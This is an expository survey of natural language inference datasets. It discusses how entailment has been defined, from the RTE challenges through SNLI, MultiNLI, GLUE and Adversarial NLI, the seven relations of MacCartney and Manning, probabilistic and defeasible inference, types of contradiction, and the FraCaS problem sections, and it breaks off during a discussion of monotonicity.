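# Which kinds of inference should natural language inference datasets cover, and do current benchmarks cover them?

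## What is natural language inference?

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. The reader, human or machine, takes a first text (the premise) as given and judges a second text (the hypothesis) in its light. Most datasets offer three labels: entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if it conflicts with the premise, and neutral if the premise leaves it undecided. Poliak (2020), in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation*, illustrates the labels with the premise "A woman is talking on the phone while standing next to a dog" and three hypotheses:

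- "A woman is on the phone." This is an entailment, since it repeats part of the premise.
- "A woman is walking her dog." This is neutral. She may have stopped in the middle of a walk, or the dog may belong to somebody else.
- "A woman is sleeping." This is a contradiction, because people do not hold phone conversations in their sleep.

Some datasets have only two labels, entailment and not-entailment. *Semantic Abstraction for Natural Language Inference* (Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez, 2026) uses the premise "A dog jumping with a ball in its mouth", which entails "An animal with a ball" but not "A cat with a ball". With two labels, the annotator doesn't have to decide whether the cat hypothesis is a contradiction or neutral. It contradicts the premise if both sentences describe the same animal, but it is neutral if there might also be a cat nearby.

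Researchers took up the task because many applications depend on it. In PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), the organisers Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini describe a program that must answer "What does Peugeot manufacture?" The program finds a sentence about a politician's visit to Peugeot's renovated car factory and must recognise that "Peugeot manufactures cars" follows. A summariser must make the same kind of judgement to drop a sentence that the rest of the summary already implies. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) still treats NLI as a building block for question answering, summarisation, fact verification and dialogue.

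Papers use "recognizing textual entailment" (RTE) and "natural language inference" for the same task. Poliak prefers "Recognizing Textual Inference", partly because critics object that many pairs in these datasets do not involve entailment as linguists define it.

### Certain and likely inferences

For a linguist or logician, a premise entails a hypothesis only if no possible situation makes the premise true and the hypothesis false. For example, "Tom is tall and thin" entails "Tom is tall". *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that this inference holds because of its form alone, whatever "tall" and "thin" mean. The step from "dog" to "animal" is also an entailment, but it depends on the meanings of the words.

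The RTE challenges, a series of competitions that the European research network PASCAL started in 2005, adopted a looser notion. In the wording that became standard, from a 2006 paper by Dagan and colleagues, a text T entails a hypothesis H when "typically, a human reading T would infer that H is most likely true". *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* gives the same definition and notes that it assumes a common human understanding of language. The first challenge also assumed common background knowledge, and its guidelines told annotators to accept inferences that were very probable but not completely certain.

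One pair from that first challenge gets different labels under the two definitions. The premise comes from a news story about a shootout in May 1993 at the airport in Guadalajara, which killed seven people, among them Cardinal Juan Jesus Posadas Ocampo. The hypothesis is that the cardinal died in 1993. Under the RTE definition this is an entailment, and the organisers labelled it as one. Under the strict definition it is neutral because, as the organisers noted, the cardinal could in theory have been badly wounded in the shooting and died in 1994.

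The looser definition suits the applications. Someone who asks a search engine when the cardinal died wants the answer "1993", without a caveat about lingering injuries. But "most likely" has no threshold, and *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs* objects that such a definition provides no norm for judging whether an inference is correct. The first challenge faced this problem in practice. Two judges agreed on only about 80% of the pairs, so the organisers discarded the rest, then removed about another 13% of the original examples because they looked controversial. The definition gave fairly clear answers for the remaining pairs partly because the organisers had removed the unclear ones.

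### Relation, phenomenon, knowledge and text

"Kinds of inference" can mean at least four different things, and an inventory (an organised list of what a dataset should contain) may list any of them. The pair about the cardinal can be classified under each meaning.

| What an inventory might list | What it describes | The pair about the cardinal |
|---|---|---|
| Inference relation | How firmly the hypothesis follows, or conflicts | Very probable, but not certain |
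| Linguistic phenomenon | The features of language or reasoning that the reader must handle | A relative clause about the killing; a date that belongs to the shootout and that the reader must carry over to the death |
| Knowledge | What the reader must bring to the text | A person whom somebody kills dies; victims of a shooting usually die soon afterwards |
| Type of text | The kind of source the premise comes from | A news report |

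These can vary separately. If the hypothesis were only that the cardinal died, it would follow strictly from the same news sentence, through the same relative clause. The same phenomenon can also occur with different labels. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) pairs "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" with "I have never seen a hummingbird", and double negation is one of the pair's tags, which name the phenomena in an item. The label is neutral when the first sentence is the premise and entailment when the second is. A dataset could therefore contain many examples of double negation and still test only one of the relations it can produce.

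The type of text in a dataset limits which kinds of inference can appear. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026) tests a method that breaks each text down into simple propositions and arranges them in a graph. This representation lowered performance by 1.9 points on photo captions, which contain few names and almost nothing about time or possibility, and by 14 points on multi-sentence passages, mostly from Wikipedia. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of text type, because people wrote the hypotheses for those passages to fool a model and so made them depend on dates, numbers and embedded clauses.

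### From FraCaS to Adversarial NLI

NLI datasets began with a set of short inference problems that Cooper, Crouch and colleagues (1996) published in *Using the Framework* for FraCaS, a European project in computational semantics. They arranged the problems under nine headings, such as quantifiers, ellipsis and temporal reference. Each problem has one or more premises and a question, usually with the answer "yes", "no" or "don't know". In *The FraCaS Textual Inference Problem Set*, MacCartney later turned the questions into declarative hypotheses, which made FraCaS an NLI dataset in the present sense.

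The RTE organisers built their data around seven applications, including question answering, information extraction and the evaluation of machine translation, and annotators collected pairs for each. The organisers asked for a reasonable balance of phenomena but did not claim that the result represented any particular distribution. The labels were true and false. According to *Survey of NLU Benchmarks Diagnosing Linguistic Phenomena* (2025), the version with the labels entailment, contradiction and neutral arrived in 2008, twelve years after FraCaS had used much the same three answers.

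Training neural networks then required far more data. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), about a hundred times larger than any comparable resource at the time. All but a few thousand of its premises are photo captions from the Flickr30k collection. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MultiNLI, which used the same method but drew on ten genres, including telephone calls, travel guides and fiction. GLUE combined nine existing language tasks into one benchmark. Four are inference tasks, including MultiNLI and a combination of four RTE datasets. Wang and colleagues also added a small diagnostic set whose examples are tagged by phenomenon. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams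 and colleagues (2019) paid people to write hypotheses that a strong model would mislabel, then retrained the model on the results, repeating the process for three rounds.

| Dataset | Published | Size | Source of the text | Main grouping of the items | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FraCaS | 1996 | 346 problems | Short sentences made up by linguists | Semantic phenomenon | MacCartney |
| RTE-1 | 2005 | 567 development and 800 test pairs | Mostly news | Application | PASCAL |
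| SNLI | 2015 | 570,152 pairs | Photo captions | None beyond the label | Bowman and colleagues |
| MultiNLI | 2018 | 432,702 pairs | Ten genres of spoken and written American English | Genre | Williams and colleagues |
| GLUE | 2018 | Four inference tasks, with 634 to about 393,000 training pairs each; 1,100 diagnostic examples | News, Wikipedia, fiction and the MultiNLI genres | Task; phenomenon in the diagnostic set | Wang and colleagues |
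| Adversarial NLI | 2020 | 169,265 pairs | Wikipedia, then also news, fiction, formal speech and how-to text | Round of collection | Nie and colleagues |

Apart from GLUE's small diagnostic set, no dataset after FraCaS in this table takes phenomena as its main principle of organisation.

NLI has since lost its central place in evaluation. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) found that among the papers announcing major large language models, only GPT-3's reported an NLI score. The datasets are still used for other purposes. *MExAS* (2026), a test of AI search agents, combines SNLI, MultiNLI, Adversarial NLI and a fact-checking dataset into one corpus in which agents must find all the contradictions.

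### How crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses

For SNLI, Bowman and colleagues hired about 2,500 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each worker saw a caption without its photograph and wrote three new captions, "using only the caption and what you know about the world". One had to be definitely true of the photo, one had to be possibly true, and one had to be definitely false. The instructions gave the caption "Two dogs are running through a field" as an example, with these suggestions:

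- "There are animals outdoors" for the definitely true caption
- "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" for the caption that might be true
- "The pets are sitting on a couch" for the definitely false caption, since dogs cannot run and sit at once

This wording is stricter than the RTE definition because it uses "definitely" where RTE uses "most likely". It still allows inferences that rely on world knowledge, so it is looser than strict entailment, which depends only on the meaning of the words.

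Bowman and colleagues worried that the right label for a pair can depend on whether its sentences describe the same event. For example, a sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific conflicts with one about a boat sinking in the Atlantic if both describe one event, but the pair is neutral if they describe two. If every pair were assumed to describe one event, a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the US Supreme Court would, oddly, contradict "I had a sandwich for lunch today". Assuming separate events would leave almost no contradictions except between broad universal statements. The researchers therefore tied both sentences to one photo, which made it natural to read them as being about the same dogs in the same field, even though nobody saw the photo. They thought this greatly reduced the problem but did not solve it.

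Williams and colleagues gave 387 workers lines from the ten genres. For each line, they asked for one sentence that was definitely correct about the situation, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. They wrote five versions of the prompt to suit the different genres, including one for the 9/11 Commission's report because of its emotional content.

Both teams then checked part of the data, about a tenth of SNLI and the development and test sets of MultiNLI. Four more workers labelled each pair, and the label with at least three of the five votes became the official one. All five agreed on about 58% of the checked pairs in each corpus, and about 2% had no majority. In SNLI, agreement beyond chance (Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. Agreement was lowest for neutral perhaps because that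 label covers the probable, the improbable and the irrelevant. *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026) calls neutrality a mixed and contested category, and cites evidence of the same weakness across several NLI datasets.

The procedure guarantees equal numbers of the three labels in the raw data, but it does not control which linguistic phenomena appear. The instructions did not require comparisons, conditionals or sentences about somebody's beliefs, so these appear only where a premise happened to contain one or a worker thought of one.

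### Why a list matters

Researchers usually report a system's results on a dataset as one number, the percentage of pairs it labels correctly. In *Towards a Taxonomy of Textual Entailments*, Przepiórkowski, Kozakoszczak and colleagues complain that this number doesn't show which phenomena a system mishandles or which knowledge it lacks. In the first RTE challenge, for example, overall accuracy mostly fell between 50% and 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Five of the systems used logical provers, yet some of the best results came from rather simple programs that compared words. Nobody could tell from the scores alone whether the provers had solved the pairs that required logic and failed elsewhere, or hadn't helped at all. A team at Microsoft got a much clearer picture of what the test required by going through the pairs by hand. They estimated that an ideal system could settle 37% of them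 from syntax alone, and 49% with a thesaurus as well.

An overall score can also hide complete failure on one kind of inference. If 100 of the 10,000 test pairs in SNLI depended on the order of events, a system could get all of them wrong and still score 99%. When Williams and colleagues introduced MultiNLI, they criticized SNLI because reasoning about time, belief and modality (what should or might be the case) is so rare in captions that it does not affect performance. More training or a better model cannot fix this, because such pairs are missing from the test data as well as the training data.

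Adding genres to a dataset makes rare phenomena more likely to appear, but counting them requires tags and a taxonomy to take the tags from. Przepiórkowski and colleagues date the demand for tagged data to about 2010. They knew of no comprehensive taxonomy when they wrote, and the most advanced attempt they found was based on an analysis of 90 pairs.

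## Which relations between premise and hypothesis should be labelled?

The labels entailment, contradiction and neutral sort pairs of sentences fairly coarsely. MacCartney and Manning (2009) propose a finer scheme in *An extended model of natural logic*. They treat a word as the set of things it applies to, so "crow" stands for the set of all crows, and sort pairs of words by how their sets overlap.

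Any two sets X and Y divide everything into four regions: things in both, things only in X, things only in Y, and things in neither. Each region is either empty or not, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Nine of these occur only when X or Y contains nothing, as with "round square cupola", or contains everything, as with "exists". MacCartney and Manning exclude those nine because such expressions are rare in everyday speech, and keep the other seven as their relations.

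In the table, the first word of each pair belongs to the premise ("It is a crow") and the second to the hypothesis ("It is a bird"). The last column shows what happens to the label if the premise becomes "It is not a crow".

| Relation | How the sets overlap | Word pair | Usual label | Label with the premise negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | X and Y are the same set | couch, sofa | Entailment | Contradiction |
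| Forward entailment | X is inside Y, and Y is larger | crow, bird | Entailment | Neutral |
| Reverse entailment | Y is inside X, and X is larger | European, French | Neutral | Contradiction |
| Negation | No overlap, and nothing is outside both | human, nonhuman | Contradiction | Entailment |
| Alternation | No overlap, but some things are outside both | cat, dog | Contradiction | Neutral |
| Cover | Some overlap, and nothing is outside both | animal, nonhuman | Neutral | Entailment |
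| Independence | Every other case | hungry, hippo | Neutral | Neutral |

Cover, the least familiar of the seven relations, holds between two terms when everything falls under at least one of them and some things fall under both. "Animal" and "nonhuman" are an example, because humans are animals, everything else is nonhuman, and a cat is both. Negating two words that exclude each other always produces this relation, as with "not a cat" and "not a dog".

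The same definitions apply to whole sentences if each sentence stands for the set of possible situations in which it is true. For example, two sentences are in alternation if no situation makes both true but some situation makes both false.

### What the usual labels merge

With two labels, the first two rows of the table count as entailment and the other five as non-entailment. Poliak gives two pairs from the RTE challenges that are both labelled "not-entailed", although their relations differ. The premise "Capital punishment is a catalyst for more crime" conflicts with the hypothesis "Capital punishment is a deterrent to crime", while the premise "Boris Becker is a former professional tennis player for Germany" is compatible with the hypothesis "Boris Becker is a Wimbledon champion".

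Three labels separate those two pairs, but each label still covers more than one relation. Entailment covers both equivalence and forward entailment, so it does not distinguish a paraphrase from a hypothesis that leaves out detail. MacCartney (2009) points out in *Natural Language Inference* that a system can still detect a paraphrase by testing for entailment in both directions.

Swapping the premise and hypothesis does not distinguish negation from alternation, which are both labelled "contradiction", because both relations are symmetrical. The difference matters when a reader combines several facts. "Fish" contradicts "human", and "human" contradicts "nonhuman", so every fish is nonhuman. "Cat" contradicts "dog", and "dog" contradicts "parrot", but no cat is a parrot. Both chains have the same labels but lead to opposite conclusions. The first conclusion follows because everything is either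 human or nonhuman, and the label "contradiction" does not record that.

Neutral is the most mixed of the three labels. It includes hypotheses that add detail to the premise (reverse entailment), hypotheses that must be true if the premise is false (cover), and hypotheses with no logical connection to the premise.

An older scheme, the monotonicity calculus, distinguishes equivalence, forward entailment and reverse entailment but cannot express exclusion, so it puts "cat" and "dog" in the same class as "hippo" and "hungry". MacCartney illustrates the problem with a chain of inferences: Garfield is a cat, so he is a mammal, so he is not a fish, so he is not a carp. The calculus supports the first and last steps but not the middle one, which depends on the fact that no mammal is a fish.

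A dataset can test all seven relations using only the ordinary labels. Each row of the table has a different combination of labels in its last two columns, so a designer can identify the relation by writing each item twice, once with the premise negated. This works cleanly for short sentences like those in the table. In longer ones, "not" may apply to only part of the sentence, and some of what the sentence takes for granted is still implied after negation.

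Asking annotators to choose directly among the seven relations looks less promising. MacCartney and Manning found even some word pairs hard to classify, such as "system" and "approach". Other pairs depend on facts about the world, such as that skiing plausibly excludes sleeping but not talking. The scheme is more useful to the person who designs the items, who can use it to check that a test of word meaning covers more than the relation between "crow" and "bird".

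### How likely is the hypothesis?

All seven relations concern what must or cannot be true. The hypothesis that the cardinal "died in 1993", after a shootout in May of that year, is therefore labelled independent, like hippos and hunger, because he could have survived into 1994. A dataset needs a second scale to separate nearly certain hypotheses from irrelevant ones.

Oren Glickman and Ido Dagan proposed one in 2005. In their definition, a text T probabilistically entails a hypothesis H if reading T makes H more likely than it was before:

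P(H is true | T) > P(H is true)

The probability on the left also measures how certain the inference is. A reader who knows nothing about the cardinal would assign a low probability to his having died in 1993, while a reader who has seen the news story would assign one close to 1, so the text entails the hypothesis.

The probabilistic definition handles sentences that cannot be false better than strict entailment does. In logic, every text entails such a sentence, even if the two are unrelated. Korman, Mack and colleagues, in *Defining Textual Entailment*, argue against the strict definition with the example that "Oswego is the capital of New York" strictly entails that El Paso either is or is not the capital of Texas. The probabilistic definition does not count this as an entailment, because the hypothesis already has a probability of 1 and no text can raise it.

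But raising a probability is a very weak requirement. "Anna bought a lottery ticket" makes "Anna won the lottery" more likely, but a question-answering system shouldn't report that she won. In practice the definition therefore needs a minimum value for the probability on the left, but like "most likely", it doesn't specify one. *Context-theoretic Semantics for Natural Language* (2020), which examines Glickman and Dagan's framework, holds that it is more accurate to speak of a degree of entailment, even though the task requires a yes or a no.

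In Uncertain NLI, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2020, annotators rate how likely the hypothesis is, given the premise, on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of applying a threshold. For the premise "A boy hits a ball with a bat", an annotator might give 0.8 to "The boy is playing baseball" and 0.1 to "The boy is the best player on his team". Both hypotheses are neutral under the strict definition, but the first is a borderline entailment under the RTE definition. Poliak reports that Chen and colleagues wanted such scales because categories do not capture how subjective the task is.

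Unlike a label, a number shows how far apart two hypotheses are, but it is harder to say what makes a number correct. The 0.8 is not based on a count of boys with bats, and an average of 0.5 could mean that every annotator was unsure, or that half were certain the hypothesis was true and half were certain it was false (a problem for the later section on disagreement). The scale is most useful for ranking hypotheses and subdividing neutral. It adds little for a pair like "crow" and "bird", where the answer should be 1.

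### Explanations and new information

Some everyday inferences do not fit the question "does H follow from T?", even with a number for an answer. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Natural Language Reasoning, A Survey*, distinguish three kinds of inference with one set of sentences:

- Deduction goes from "Aristotle is a human" and "All humans will die" to "Aristotle will die". If the premises are true, the conclusion must be.
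- Induction goes from "Aristotle is a human" and "Aristotle will die" to the general rule that all humans will die.
- Abduction goes from "Aristotle will die" and the rule to "Aristotle is a human", as the best explanation of the fact.

Only deduction is certain. Aristotle could be somebody's dog.

In abductive NLI, a task that Bhagavatula and colleagues introduced in 2019, the system picks the more likely of two explanations. Each item contains an earlier observation, a later one, and two hypotheses about what happened in between. For example, the observations might be that Maria left a cake on the kitchen table, and that an hour later she found crumbs on the floor and her dog asleep beside them. "The dog ate the cake" is a better explanation than "A neighbour came in and ate the cake".

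The correct answer to an abductive item is only the better of two explanations and may still be improbable, so it does not show that the premise supports the hypothesis in the RTE sense. The other explanation may well be true, so a designer cannot convert abductive items into ordinary ones by labelling the winner "entailment" and the loser "contradiction".

Defeasible NLI (Rudinger et al., 2020) adds a third text, called an update, to the premise and a plausible but uncertain hypothesis. The system must decide whether the update strengthens or weakens the hypothesis. In the cardinal's case, "Doctors kept him alive for several months" weakens the hypothesis that he died in 1993, and "His funeral took place in June 1993" strengthens it. In the notation above, an update U is a strengthener if P(H | T and U) > P(H | T). This is Glickman and Dagan's inequality with the premise treated as part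 of what the reader already knows. The task needs no threshold because the system judges only the direction of change.

Ordinary RTE pairs already have this property. A strict entailment survives any addition to the premise. For example, if a crow is a bird, then a crow with a broken wing is a bird. Yu and colleagues contrast this with the conclusion that birds can fly, which someone might draw from parrots and eagles and then abandon after learning about ostriches. Korman and colleagues conclude that extra information can cancel textual entailment in the same way. Designers therefore need updates, not only fixed pairs, to test whether a system that labels the cardinal's pair correctly also recognises what would change the answer.

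### Who decides what follows?

In 2005 Annie Zaenen, Lauri Karttunen and Richard Crouch objected to the mixture of inferences in the first RTE challenge. As Poliak reports, they noted that the pairs required world knowledge and two kinds of implicature (roughly, what a speaker suggests without stating) as well as entailments. They preferred the name "textual inference", and they wanted the organisers to define the types of inference and mark them in the data. They argued that a language system cannot be blamed for not knowing "what goes on in the world", but that a system that cannot handle textual inferences does not understand language.

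Marking the types would help explain overall scores, since a system may fail on the cardinal example either because it lacks information about how soon shooting victims usually die or because it cannot parse a relative clause.

Their division between language and the world is harder to defend. "A dog is an animal" could be a fact about the word "dog" or about dogs. "There are Algerians in Paris" seems to clearly entail "There are Algerians in France", but Korman and colleagues point out that the inference is not strict, because Paris could come to belong to another country. Annotators who must mark the source of every inference will meet many such cases.

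Christopher Manning argued in 2006 that ordinary readers should set the standard, which was "what a human would be happy to infer from a piece of text" (quoted by Arkoudas and Batzoglou in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*). Manning wanted the judges to be awake, careful and moderately well informed, but not semanticists, and to use whatever background knowledge they normally bring to a text. Manning's April talk, *Robust Textual Inference* (2006), similarly described the task as drawing the conclusions a human would, using any common sense required.

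Manning took his examples from applications. A search for evidence that mobile phones affect male fertility should find an article about phones and sperm counts, although the two texts share almost no words. A company that receives the complaint "My Squeezebox regularly skips during music playback" should conclude that the customer has set up the device and can hear music through it. A dataset limited to strict entailment would leave out many of the inferences such users need. MacCartney gives the similar example of "Several airlines polled saw costs grow more than expected". Most people would accept from this that some of the companies in the poll reported cost increases, although the airlines could have had increases without reporting them.

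This is a good argument for including such pairs, but a weaker one for thinking that ordinary judgement makes definitions unnecessary, because ordinary judges disagree. In the second RTE challenge, pairs of annotators agreed on 89% of the test items on average. The organisers then discarded 18% of the pairs because annotators disagreed about them, and about another quarter because they were controversial, too difficult or redundant. The organisers of the first challenge had also discarded unclear cases.

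Crouch, Karttunen and Zaenen replied in *Circumscribing Is Not Excluding*. They had asked for plausible inferences to be marked as a different type, not removed. Manning's applications are not an argument against that request, because a search engine can use every pair regardless of type, and a developer can sort the pairs by type to investigate why the search engine fails.

All three critics co-wrote *Precision-focused Textual Inference* (Bobrow, Condoravdi and colleagues, 2007), which describes two versions of a system that the team entered in the third RTE challenge. One version applied a strict test for entailment and contradiction, and the other applied a looser test. The official labels did not distinguish strict entailments from merely plausible ones, so the scores could not show whether the strict version had found the pairs it was built to find.

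A dataset can adopt both positions because they address different questions. Ordinary readers can judge whether they would accept the hypothesis. A trained annotator can then mark whether it follows strictly or only probably, and what knowledge it needs, with "unclear" allowed for cases like Paris.

### When readers are wrong

This division of labour does not fully answer Arkoudas and Batzoglou's complaint that the RTE definition provides no norm. They call the usual practice "entailment by democracy", because an inference counts as correct if typical annotators accept it. That is reasonable for studying how people use language. But psychologists have documented many systematic errors in human reasoning, which experts also make, and a model could score well by copying them.

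For example, many people accept that the premise "All roses are flowers, and some flowers fade quickly" entails the hypothesis "Some roses fade quickly", probably because roses do fade quickly. The hypothesis does not follow, since the flowers that fade quickly might all be poppies. If most annotators accept the inference, the official label will be entailment, and a model that gives the logically correct answer will be marked wrong.

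How much this matters depends on the data. Most photo captions leave little room for mistakes in logic, and the step from "two dogs are running" to "there are animals outdoors" is safe under either standard. Mistakes are more likely with items about quantifiers, conditionals and probabilities, which a designer would add to improve on captions.

Korman and colleagues offer a definition that would meet the objection. They agree that the RTE definition, which requires that a typical reader would infer H, is better than any purely logical one, but they find cases where it gives the wrong result. A person who reads "Lions are dangerous" would infer "I am reading something right now", and a person who reads "All your base are belong to us" would infer that the author is not a native speaker of English. Neither inference comes from what the sentence means. Korman and colleagues therefore require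 that a typical reader would be *justified* in inferring what H expresses from what T expresses. Readers who accept the syllogism about roses are not justified, so it is not an entailment.

The drawback is that a vote no longer settles the label, because somebody has to decide what is justified. Logic can decide that for the syllogism, but for the airlines there is no better authority than careful readers. A sensible policy would take the label from logic or arithmetic where they give an answer and from readers elsewhere. It would keep the readers' votes in both cases, so that researchers can check whether a model's mistakes resemble human ones.

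### Do the two sentences describe the same event?

Whether "Gary gave John a dollar" contradicts "John gave Gary a dollar" depends on two assumptions about what the sentences refer to, whichever labels a dataset uses.

The sentences don't conflict if the two Garys or the two Johns are different people. If they are the same people, both sentences can still be true, because John may have borrowed a dollar on Monday and paid it back on Friday. The sentences conflict only if they also describe a single handover, since the giver and the receiver cannot be swapped in the same transaction. In terms of the seven relations, the pair is in alternation if there was one handover and independent if there may have been two.

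The strict definition of contradiction, that no possible situation makes both sentences true, does not help here, because it applies only after somebody has decided whether the first sentence means "Gary gave John a dollar at some time" or "Gary gave John a dollar on the occasion in question". MacCartney and Manning's rule for names does not settle the question either. Under this rule, two names are equivalent if they refer to the same person and in alternation if they do not, as with JFK and FDR. "JFK won the 1960 election" conflicts with "FDR won the 1960 election" because an election has one winner, but "JFK visited Ohio" and "FDR visited Ohio" are compatible.

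For the diagnostic set in GLUE, Wang and colleagues had annotators assume that the two sentences refer to the same things. If both sentences in the dollar pair describe the same handover, they contradict each other. SNLI had already taken much the same approach by tying both sentences to one photograph. The assumption matches how people read two sentences placed side by side, but annotators may differ on when to drop it if the sentences are on different topics, as with the Supreme Court appointment and the sandwich.

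Anyone who distrusts the distinction between neutral and contradiction can also use Wang and colleagues' fallback of merging the two labels and scoring only entailment against everything else. This removes most of the difficulty. "Gary gave John a dollar" entails "Gary gave John some money" whether or not the reader has one occasion in mind, because any handover of a dollar is a handover of money. The reader must still assume that both sentences refer to the same Gary and the same John. The drawback, as the capital punishment pair showed, is that the score no longer measures whether a system can tell a conflict from a gap in the evidence. A fact-checker needs that distinction, so it seems better to keep three labels, state the assumption about reference in the guidelines, and report the two-label score as well.

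### Types of contradiction

In 2008, Marie-Catherine de Marneffe, Anna Rafferty and Christopher Manning studied contradiction as a separate relation. They counted two sentences as contradictory if both were extremely unlikely to be true together, a standard that parallels "most likely" in the RTE definition of entailment. They also assumed matching noun phrases refer to the same thing unless something clearly indicates otherwise. MacCartney notes that they tested their system on contradictions "in the wild" as well as on pairs from the RTE challenges.

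They sorted contradictions by what produces the conflict. The examples in the table are simple illustrations.

| Source of the conflict | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Antonymy | Car sales rose in March | Car sales fell in March |
| Negation | The strike ended on Friday | The strike did not end on Friday |
| Numbers and dates | The explosion killed exactly 50 people | The explosion killed exactly 28 people |
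| Factivity and modality (whether the wording commits the speaker to an event) | The gangster didn't manage to escape | The gangster escaped |
| Structure | Gary gave John a dollar | John gave Gary a dollar |
| Other differences in wording | The committee found that the minister had done nothing wrong | The committee accused the minister |
| World knowledge | The firm opened its first foreign branch in 1989 | The firm started up in 1995 |

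De Marneffe and colleagues regarded contradictions that come from an opposite word, a "not" or a mismatched number as comparatively easy to detect, because these are visible in the wording. The other types require a system to work out who did what to whom, or to know that a firm has to exist before it can open a branch.

These types describe what a reader must notice to find the conflict, so they belong with the tags for phenomena and knowledge rather than with MacCartney and Manning's seven relations. An inventory can apply the same tags to entailments. The strike pair is negation in MacCartney and Manning's sense, since one of its sentences must be true, but most of the other pairs are in alternation, since both sentences can be false. The explosion may have killed 35 people, and Gary and John may never have exchanged a dollar. A dataset that labels contradictions without their types can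 fill up with easy ones. A crowdworker who has to write a "definitely false" sentence can simply insert "not", and a system that learns to look for that word will get those items right without comparing the two sentences.

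## Which phenomena of grammar and logic should be covered?

How firmly a hypothesis follows from a premise depends on particular features of grammar and logic, so a dataset needs items that test each one. FraCaS is a good place to start because it chose the phenomena first and then wrote sentences to test them.

Cooper and colleagues held that drawing inferences is part of understanding language and is therefore the best test of a system. In their list, the premises are normally the only information a system may use, so a problem about a Swede who won a Nobel prize includes the premise "Every Swede is a Scandinavian". The list also contains many inferences that fail, because a system could pass a test of only valid inferences by always answering yes.

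### The nine sections of FraCaS

Of the 346 FraCaS problems, 192 have a single premise and the rest have two to five. By MacCartney's count, the answer is "yes" for 180 problems, "don't know" for 94 and "no" for 31. The remaining 41 have a more complicated answer, such as "Yes, on one reading", or no answer. Because so few answers are "no", FraCaS provides little evidence about whether a system can recognise a contradiction.

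The table shows one problem from each section. ITEL and APCOM are invented companies, and MTALK is something that ITEL makes.

| Section | Problems | Premises | Hypothesis | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers | 80 | No delegate finished the report on time. | No delegate finished the report. | Don't know | Somebody may have finished it late |
| Plurals | 33 | The people who were at the meeting voted for a new chairman. | Everyone at the meeting voted for a new chairman. | Don't know | A few people may have abstained |
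| Anaphora (pronouns and similar references) | 28 | Two out of ten machines are missing. They have been removed. | Eight machines have been removed. | Don't know | "They" refers to the two missing machines, not to the other eight |
| Ellipsis (words left out) | 55 | John spoke to Mary at four o'clock. So did Bill. | Bill spoke to Mary at four o'clock. | Yes | "So did" stands for everything said about John, including the time |
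| Adjectives | 23 | All mice are small animals. Mickey is a large mouse. | Mickey is a large animal. | No | "Large" here means large for a mouse |
| Comparatives | 31 | ITEL won more orders than APCOM did. APCOM won ten orders. | ITEL won at least eleven orders. | Yes | Any whole number above ten is at least eleven |
| Temporal reference | 75 | Smith wrote a report for two hours. | Smith wrote a report. | Don't know | She may not have finished it |
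| Verbs | 8 | ITEL was building MTALK in 1993. | ITEL finished MTALK in 1993. | Don't know | "Was building" describes work in progress |
| Attitudes | 13 | Smith believed that ITEL had won the contract in 1992. | ITEL won the contract in 1992. | Don't know | Beliefs can be false |

Many FraCaS problems have a near-twin with a different answer. If Smith wrote a report "in two hours" instead of "for two hours", she did write a report, because "in" measures the time she took to complete it. If ITEL "built" MTALK in 1993, it finished MTALK that year, and if Smith "knew" that ITEL had won the contract, ITEL had won it. After the sentence about the missing machines, "They were all here yesterday" refers to all ten. Newer datasets would do well to include such pairs, because a program that only checks how many words the premise and hypothesis share will tend to give both twins the same answer, and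 so get one of them wrong.

The number of problems in a section is a poor guide to its importance. The quantifier section has the most problems because quantifiers are easy to vary systematically. It tests sixteen determiners, from "an" and "every" to "neither" and "at most ten", in the same five patterns. Only one problem covers sluicing, in which a speaker leaves out everything in an embedded question except the question word ("John had his paper accepted. Bill doesn't know why."). A system's answer to one problem is almost no evidence of how well it handles sluicing. The eight problems in the verb section understate the coverage of that topic, because problems outside that section that contrast "for two hours" with "in two hours" also concern whether a verb describes a completed event.

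Ambiguity causes trouble when researchers turn FraCaS into an ordinary three-label dataset. "Every representative and client was at the meeting" entails that every representative was there if it is about every representative and every client, but not if it is about people who are both. Cooper and colleagues list this problem twice, once with each answer, and they repeat three other problems in the same way. A system that sees only the sentences must give both copies the same answer, so it will always get one wrong. A designer could reword such items to remove the ambiguity or accept either label.

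### Monotonicity

Sixty-four of the eighty quantifier problems test monotonicity, which is about whether a true sentence stays true when part of it is made more general or more specific. A position in a sentence is upward if a more general expression can replace the original without making a true sentence false, and downward if a more specific one can. A determiner such as "some" governs two positions, the noun that follows it and the predicate.

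**Some.** "Some Irish delegates finished the survey on time" entails both "Some delegates finished the survey on time" and "Some Irish delegates finished the survey". Both changes make the sentence more general, so both positions are upward. Adding "Irish" or "on time" is not valid, because the delegates who finished may have been Portuguese or late.

With **"no"**, the safe direction is the opposite, from general to specific. If no delegate finished the report, then no Scandinavian delegate finished it, and no delegate finished it on time. Both the subject and the predicate are downward positions, so the hypothesis can be longer and more detailed than the premise and still follow from it.

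**Every** is downward entailing in its noun and upward entailing in its predicate. "Every delegate finished the report on time" entails both "Every Irish delegate finished the report on time", which narrows the noun, and "Every delegate finished the report", which broadens the predicate.

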